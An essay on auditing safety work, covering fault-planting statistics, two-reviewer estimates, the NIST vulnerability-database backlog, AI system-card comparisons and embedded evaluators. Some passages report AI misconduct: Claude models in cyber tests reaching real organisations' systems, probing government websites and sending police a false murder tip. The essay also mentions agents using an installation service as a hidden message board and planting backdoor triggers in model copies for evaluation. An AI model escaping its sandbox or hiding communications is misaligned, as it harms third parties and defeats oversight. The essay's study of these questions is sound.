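One such test is to plant faults and count how many the staff find. An audit firm could put false invoices into a copy of a client's file. An AI company could train a copy of a model to write working attack code only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, then give the copy to its evaluators without telling them about the fault. Incident responders could receive simulated alerts mixed in with real ones. METR used a similar idea when it traced 100 messages in the Hugging Face records, starting from items known to exist and counting how many the transcripts contained.

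Suppose staff find 18 of 20 planted faults one year and 11 of 20 the next. Their detection rate has fallen from 90 to 55 percent, but with so few faults the drop could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely such a difference would be if the staff were equally good in both years.

Across the two years, staff missed 11 of the 40 faults. If each fault was equally likely to be among those missed, the chance that exactly k of the misses fall in the first year is:

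P(k) = (20 choose k) × (20 choose 11 − k) / (40 choose 11)

The probabilities for k = 0, 1 and 2 add up to about 0.015. A split at least as uneven in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, is about 0.03.

That is fairly good evidence of a real decline, but not of its size. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate is 68 to 99 percent in the first year and 32 to 77 percent in the second. Smaller tests are much less useful. Finding 9 of 10 faults one year and 5 of 10 the next gives a p-value of about 0.14, even though the drop in the detection rate is larger.

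The test assumes that the faults are equally hard to find in both years, that finding one doesn't help staff find another, and that staff don't know which faults are planted. Staff will seem to get worse if the organisers become better at hiding faults, and may seem to improve if the organisers reuse faults that staff recognise. Organisers can reduce both problems by preparing one large set of faults and drawing each year's from it at random, without reusing any.

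People can only plant faults they have already thought of. A team might catch every hidden trigger phrase and still miss agents using a software installation service as a message board. The detection rate for planted faults therefore probably overstates how well the team would detect unfamiliar dangers. Planting can also cause harm if a fault reaches a live product, so organisers should plant faults only in copies and keep a list of what to remove.

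### Comparing two independent reviews

Another test estimates how many real faults the staff missed. Two reviewers examine the same system separately. For example, one might find 12 faults and the other 10, with six on both lists.

The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that reviewer finds about half of all faults, then the 10 they found are half of the total, which makes 20. The general formula is:

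N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Here n₁ and n₂ are the two reviewers' totals and m is the number of faults they both found. Together they found 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6), so they probably both missed about four. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With four faults in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 30, with 12 missed, and with eight in common it would be 15, with one missed.

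The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The reviewers work independently. If they talk, or use the same checklist, they will find more of the same faults and the estimate will be too low.
- Each fault is about equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others subtle, the estimate will again be too low.
- Both reviewers look for the same things. If one concentrates on networks and the other on biology, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high.
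- The findings are genuine, and someone can tell when two descriptions refer to the same fault. False findings and missed matches both raise the estimate.

When some faults are much harder to find than others, the formula can greatly underestimate the total. Suppose a system has ten obvious faults, which both reviewers always find, and 20 subtle ones, of which each reviewer independently finds a fifth. Each then reports 14 faults, with about 11 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 18. Together they have found about 17, so they appear to have missed one fault when they have missed about 13. Where difficulty varies this much, the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

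A PCAOB re-inspection of an audit isn't independent, because the inspectors work from the first auditor's file. An independent second review costs about as much as the first, but an organisation can spend less by repeating only a random sample of its checks.

### The backlog in the National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database is a good example for applying these measures because NIST, which runs it, has published dated notices about its work, and a government inspector has examined the records. The database lists known flaws in software and hardware. New entries arrive automatically from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors. Analysts then add a severity score, the type of weakness and a list of affected products, which NIST calls "enrichment". Security teams use this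 information to decide what to fix first.

NIST (2026) says that it previously aimed to analyse every entry. The table summarises NIST's announcements, using *NVD News* for 2024 and the *National Vulnerability Database* page for later years.

| Date | NIST's announcement |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | "Temporary delays" in analysis |
| 25 April 2024 | A growing backlog, due partly to more software and less support from another agency |
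| 29 May 2024 | New contract; backlog expected to clear by the end of the fiscal year, in September |
| 13 November 2024 | Full team of analysts in place, but the earlier estimate was "optimistic" |
| 19 March 2025 | Submissions rose 32 percent in 2024, and the backlog is still growing |
| 2 April 2025 | Updates to entries from before 2018 deferred |
| 15 April 2026 | Routine analysis only for entries that meet new criteria |

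NIST could have seen from its own records in May 2024 that it would not be able to clear its backlog by September, as planned. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the backlog stood at about 13,000 entries at the start of June. To clear it on time, NIST had to process about 6,200 entries a month, but the inspectors estimated that a fully trained team working on nothing else could process only 5,300. NIST had no fully trained team until November, and it also gave the analysts other work, such as answering emails. It never processed more than 5,000 entries in a month, and by the end of 2025 the backlog exceeded 27,000.

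NIST was short of money. CISA had provided nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, about half of the database's funding, and nothing the following year. But the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General also blames poor planning. Managers had known since July 2022 that their contractor would be ineligible for the next contract, yet they let the existing contract lapse in February 2024 with no replacement. The inspectors also say the division chief was unwilling to ask for more funds. NIST disputes this, saying the division did ask and that its laboratory budget had fallen by about $20 million.

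NIST meanwhile enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. But submissions rose faster, by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, so the team could still fall behind. Some of the extra output may have come from doing less work per entry. In May 2025 NIST reduced the time it expected analysts to spend on each entry, and in June it decided to stop scoring entries that someone else had already scored. It had also improved the analysts' tools, so part of the increase was probably a real gain in efficiency.

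### How a backlog can disappear overnight

In April 2026 NIST began prioritizing three groups of entries: flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that an executive order defines as critical (announcement quoted in Jericho, *NVD Gives Up*, 2026). NIST moved all backlogged entries published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

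Jericho, a harsh critic with experience of commercial vulnerability databases, recorded the figures on NIST's online dashboard before and after the change.

| Status | 14 April 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for analysis | 32,495 | 3,255 |
| Under analysis | 1,042 | 823 |
| Deferred, renamed Not Scheduled | 94,546 | 123,755 |
| Total | 128,083 | 127,833 |

The queue shrank by 90 percent in a day, but the total number of entries fell by only 250. Nearly all the entries that left the queue had moved to the bottom row.

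The same change can make coverage appear to recover. On 14 April the database held 326,849 entries, excluding those the CVE programme had rejected. About 33,500 were awaiting or undergoing analysis, so coverage was roughly 90 percent. The next day, leaving the 29,000 or so newly unscheduled entries out of the denominator would have raised coverage to almost 99 percent, while keeping them in would have left it at 90 percent. These figures are rough because they count everything outside the backlog as fully analysed, including old entries whose updates NIST had deferred. NIST did not claim that coverage had risen.

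Even 90 percent overstates recent coverage, because the denominator includes more than two decades of older entries, most of which NIST had processed before the trouble began. VulnCheck (2024), a security company, counted only the 25,357 entries added between 12 February and 21 September 2024 and found that NIST had not fully analysed 72.4 percent of them. However, 85.9 percent had a severity score, often from CISA or whoever submitted the flaw. Coverage of these entries was therefore about 28 percent if only a full analysis counts, but 86 percent if any severity score counts.

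Critics can also misread denominators. The number of "Not Scheduled" entries fell to 103,786 on 16 April and to 46,788 by 7 May. NIST had announced that it would move the entries deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches, and most of the drops were just under 20,000, which fits that explanation. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, had set aside that category as irrelevant. He found no other category that explained where the entries had gone, and called it a shell game. NIST had analysed these entries once and someone had later changed them, so their depth in the coverage formula would be somewhere between 0 and 1.

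NIST announced this narrowing publicly, with the date, the criteria and the reason. It admitted that the criteria might miss some serious flaws and invited users to request analysis by email. Its earlier reporting was worse. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that two dashboard figures were wrong from at least March to July 2025, and that by the end of the year NIST had gone more than nine months without publishing an update on the backlog. In its notice of 24 July 2025, NIST said it had corrected the counts but did not say how long they had been wrong.

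The new label also combines different reasons for not analysing an entry. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Status* page, a "Not Scheduled" entry may be outside the declared scope, or NIST may not have prioritised it because of "resource or other concerns". Someone measuring scope needs to count these groups separately, because an entry that NIST would analyse if it had more staff is a better sign of a shortage than one it has decided not to cover.

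### Timeliness and accuracy

An entry can count as complete and still arrive too late or be wrong. NIST says it has always given priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which federal civilian agencies generally have two weeks to fix. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General examined 226 of these flaws and found that NIST had been late with 34 percent. NIST had set no deadline, so the inspectors used their own standard of one weekday. NIST adopted a similar goal of one business day when it changed its rules in April 2026.

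The inspectors also tested how consistently people score severity. Three of their own specialists divided up a random sample so that two scored each flaw independently. They completed 69, and the two sets of ratings matched exactly on only eight, or 12 percent. The test was strict, because it required the same string of ratings and not just a similar score. NIST replied that its analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks every score. The result suggests that two qualified people can follow the same written standard and disagree, which would make it hard to match findings in a two-review estimate. The test doesn't measure how often NIST's analysts are wrong.

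On the day it announced the new criteria, NIST learned that about 4,500 entries had the wrong numerical score under the newest version of the scoring system. These made up 19 percent of all entries with such a score, and nearly all the wrong scores were too high. The errors came from a fault in how NIST calculated and stored the scores. A handful of planted test entries with known correct scores could have revealed the fault, whereas all 4,500 entries would have counted as done in a coverage figure. NIST promised an automated check by the end of May.

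The number of entries is still rising quickly. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. If NIST analysed 42,000 entries again, it would cover about 44 percent of the year's new entries, or less if some of the 42,000 were old ones.

In August NIST asked the public what metrics it should use to judge its modernisation of the database, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Wants to Modernize National Vulnerability Database for AI Age*. NIST could publish a table with a row for each month since January 2024, showing how many entries arrived and the number that analysts have since completed, partly completed or left unscheduled. Each month's total would stay the same even if NIST changed its priorities.

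## What outsiders can check

People outside a company can compare what it publishes from one year to the next, which may show that the company has weakened a promise or stopped reporting a test. They can't see its timesheets, alert logs or list of planned checks, so they depend on auditors and evaluators who have access, through the company or by law, to find out what testers did.

### Comparing published documents

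A reader who wants a comparison that other people can repeat could follow these steps:

1. Save every dated version of the company's safety framework and system cards, because a company can edit or remove a web page.
2. Write the questions before reading the newest document, and take most of them from the oldest, so that dropped checks stay on the list.
3. Give each question a code. "Present" means that the newer document describes a check at least as strong as before, and "weaker" means the same check with less depth, frequency or independence. "Replaced" means that the company answers an easier or different question instead. "Absent" means that the company says it no longer does the check.
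4. If the document doesn't mention the check, code it "unknown" and ask the company.
5. Have two people code everything separately, then publish their disagreements along with the results.

The table shows three invented entries for a fictional developer.

| Question | Last year's system card | This year's system card | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did biology experts try to get dangerous help from the model? | 12 experts for three weeks | Six experts for four days | Weaker |
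| Can the model attack a practice network unaided? | Two successes in ten attempts | "No more capable than our previous model" | Replaced |
| Did testers fine-tune the model for misuse? | Yes, with scores | No mention | Unknown |

In the first entry, expert time fell 87 percent, from 180 working days to 24, though the statement that experts had tested the model would be true on both cards. In the second entry, the comparison may be sound, but readers can no longer tell how often the attack succeeds.

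The third entry is the easiest to get wrong. A critic might write that the developer had stopped running the fine-tuning test, when it may have run the test without reporting it. It is a little more informative when a company leaves a promise out of a new version of its safety framework, because the company is no longer bound by that promise, though its staff may still be doing the work.

The result should be a range when some entries are unknown. If 18 of 30 questions are present, seven are weaker, replaced or absent, and five are unknown, between 60 and 77 percent of the original checks remain at full strength. The company can narrow this range by disclosing the status of the five unknown questions.

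Two coders will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose they give the same code to 24 of the 30 questions, or 80 percent, when chance alone would have produced 50 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so they achieved 60 percent of the possible improvement over chance. Low agreement may mean that the coders were careless or that the document is vague. Two sensible people could easily disagree about whether testing a "near-final" model is weaker than testing the final one.

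Companies and evaluators can save readers much of this work. After METR revised its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it kept both versions available and included an appendix on their differences.

### Existing scorecards

Several groups already score what AI developers publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. Its three lead authors each started from an earlier checklist and separately added details they thought readers needed. They then revised the result after comments from specialists. A system card gets one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and zero for each it doesn't meet.

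*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three system cards from spring 2025. Developers wrote these cards before the standard existed, so they are a good baseline for judging later ones. Readers should compare the cards criterion by criterion, because a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another and leave the total unchanged.

STREAM measures how well a developer describes its tests, so a weak test that the model card describes fully could outscore a thorough one that gets a single line. The first version covers only chemistry and biology, so a developer could drop its cyber tests without lowering its score.

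The Foundation Model Transparency Index is much broader. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to economic effects. The table's figures come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Questions | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 | Public documents |
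| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 | Reports submitted by the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Heavily revised | Company reports for seven, researchers' own searches for six |

In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

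Changes in method account for some of the sharp rise in the averages in 2024 and some of the steep fall in 2025. Much of the rise came from the reports that companies wrote for the index, which published new information on an average of nearly 17 questions each. In 2025 the researchers changed the questions, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and had to search for information on the six companies that submitted no report.

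Neither new entrants nor missing reports can explain the whole fall. Six companies that were scored in both years also dropped, by between two points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral). The researchers had to search for information on both Mistral and Anthropic because their reports were missing, yet Anthropic lost only five points. Meta, which did not require such a search, lost 29. The new questions may have been harder. If the researchers also scored the same companies on the old questions, readers could see how much disclosure had declined.

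Some disclosure clearly declined. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon the training emitted, but in 2025 it didn't. Its total transparency score was still among the top three in 2025, so anyone looking only at the ranking would have missed the decline.

The researchers had reason to change the questions because companies now build and sell models differently. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would change them. But like STREAM, the index measures disclosure, and a company can be very open about a limited set of tests. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced the answer from its training data.

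Readers also need to know whether the testers had the model's safeguards switched on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, that companies should report results both before and after they add safeguards. The first set shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and the second shows whether the safeguards work.

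They illustrated this with four models from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of a set of chemistry questions correctly, so they looked equally risky on knowledge alone. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 percent, so it looked much like o1 on refusals alone. But Gemini answered only 45 percent of the chemistry questions correctly, so someone who broke through the safeguards of both models would get more dangerous help from o1.

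The demonstration was rough because Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal, and because they chose their risk cut-offs arbitrarily. But their point about reporting still holds. If a developer reports tests without safeguards one year and only tests with them the next, scores may fall because the model refuses more, even if it has become more capable. Anyone comparing system cards should therefore ask about each kind of test separately. OpenAI's objection to repeating capability tests on a model with safeguards is compatible with this, as long as OpenAI publishes the results of its separate safeguard tests.

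### Anthropic's second look at its own tests

Comparing documents can't reveal a problem that a company hasn't noticed. Anthropic's 2026 review of its old test records shows how much a company can miss on its first attempt, even when looking for a specific kind of failure.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cyber tests for cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, in which models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic contacted two of the organisations, and neither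 had noticed the access.

The review of 141,006 runs covered only the cyber tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In a further report on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

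Anthropic found the gap while preparing to show the records to METR, before METR's investigation had begun. It might have found the gap sooner by checking whether a random sample of the runs it had left out really had no internet access.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked, though four is a small sample. Anthropic had already found the January case before this larger search, though SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* could suggest that the search discovered it.

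The larger search found no other cases of "similar or worse severity", which did not rule out less serious ones. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to break into or interfere with federal, state and local government websites in the US, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. One model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which they flagged as spam. Anthropic found these cases, too, by reviewing its test transcripts.

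Anthropic also changed its explanation after looking again. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models had been told that they had no internet access. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Publishing early was still the right decision, because the affected organisations needed to know. But in July a reader could reasonably have asked how Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs, how many it had excluded, and whether anyone had checked a sample of the excluded runs.

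Anthropic was more explicit about the limits of its September report. It said it had not yet studied the January incident as deeply as the others, and that the report left out an incident Britain's AISI had reported while testing Claude Mythos 5. It also agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, with an option to extend it. METR can examine transcripts from outside the incident dates, whereas OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigators to 18 days of activity.

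### Who sets the scope of an audit

A company could have its own auditors look for gaps like this one before an incident. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. The chief audit executive proposes a plan, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. The board therefore decides the scope and can see when something is dropped from the plan. The public can't see this unless the company publishes the plan. The company also pays for the auditors' work.

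The usual standard is for internal auditors to review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Outsiders who managed to get audit plans would therefore need about three years of them before they could conclude that the auditors had abandoned a subject.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may distrust an in-house team because it is judging its own company. They favour having an internal chief who brings in outside specialists. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance, but lets them decide who does the work.

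For outside audits, Miles Brundage and his colleagues at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, proposed the four assurance levels described earlier, which leave open who should pay. If a company published the level of each audit, readers could tell from a drop in level that its audits had less depth. But two audits at the same level can cover different subjects, so readers would also need a list of what had changed since the last one.

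Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of AI developers starting in 2028. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. The requirement will do most to prevent unannounced narrowing if auditors have to list anything they examined last time but not this time. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in financial audits, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to shorten that list or omit it. It would therefore be safer for the law, rather than the contract, to require auditors to publish it.

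Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena want a federal investigator, which would take the choice away from the company. The investigator could choose its own questions and demand records, as the Columbia board did with NASA's old launch pictures. Taxpayers would presumably pay for it.

A statutory investigator would still have limits. It would normally arrive after something had gone wrong, so it would do little to detect gradual cuts at a company that had been lucky so far. Politicians could restrict it, as White House officials restricted CAISI when they told it to stop publishing. It could also run short of staff, so the law should require it to publish any question it drops during an inquiry and explain why.

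### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about release and talk directly to employees. This would let them notice that a test had been shortened while there was still time to run it in full. Anthropic also admitted that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

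By mid-October six METR employees had offices and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model design. The table shows the three levels of access that Anthropic is developing, as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

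| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second | METR |

The duty to disclose a reduction in scope therefore depends on the level. METR says its report will describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, would need Anthropic's permission to disclose that Anthropic had cut its review short, if that happened, at least under the first-level terms. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

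The evaluators are also funded differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators. Anthropic's update says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry it will evaluate.

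The company still chooses its evaluators in every case. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

### The objections

The most obvious objection to audits is that they are expensive. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for this work. Audits also take time from the people being audited, who have to give interviews and find documents when they could be testing models. Gomez and colleagues rank audits of the models themselves as the most expensive kind, because they need scarce specialists and become outdated quickly. Comparing published documents is much cheaper, so outsiders can use it to decide where an audit is most needed.

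Some of what an auditor sees could help an attacker or a competitor, so companies have good reason to keep it confidential. But confidentiality can also hide the basis for a conclusion, as Anthropic's redactions did in the assessment of its research speed. In that assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of support is missing. In an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) also assessed how much the company had redacted and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.

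Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can be too accommodating. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes a trial with several developers, METR disclosed that it had offered a "silent exit option", which suggests that a company could withdraw without the public hearing about it. If so, readers can't tell whether any company dropped out. METR also wrote that it had been fairly selective about which redactions to contest, and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

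There may also be too few auditors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners. His company might benefit if Anthropic hired more outsiders, but six people is a small team for this much work. A small team could still produce solid evidence by checking a random sample of Anthropic's tests and publishing the sample size.

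Finally, audits can turn into checklists. Auditors may confirm that a policy exists and that someone signed it without finding out whether it works. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that in 2017 had written risk registers and incident procedures but had not fixed known flaws that attackers then used. Publishing a fixed list of audit questions could make this worse, because companies would prepare for those questions, but comparing audits between years requires a fixed list. An auditor could keep the list short, reserve perhaps a third of the hours for questions the company doesn't know in advance, and report each year how many of those hours the team used.
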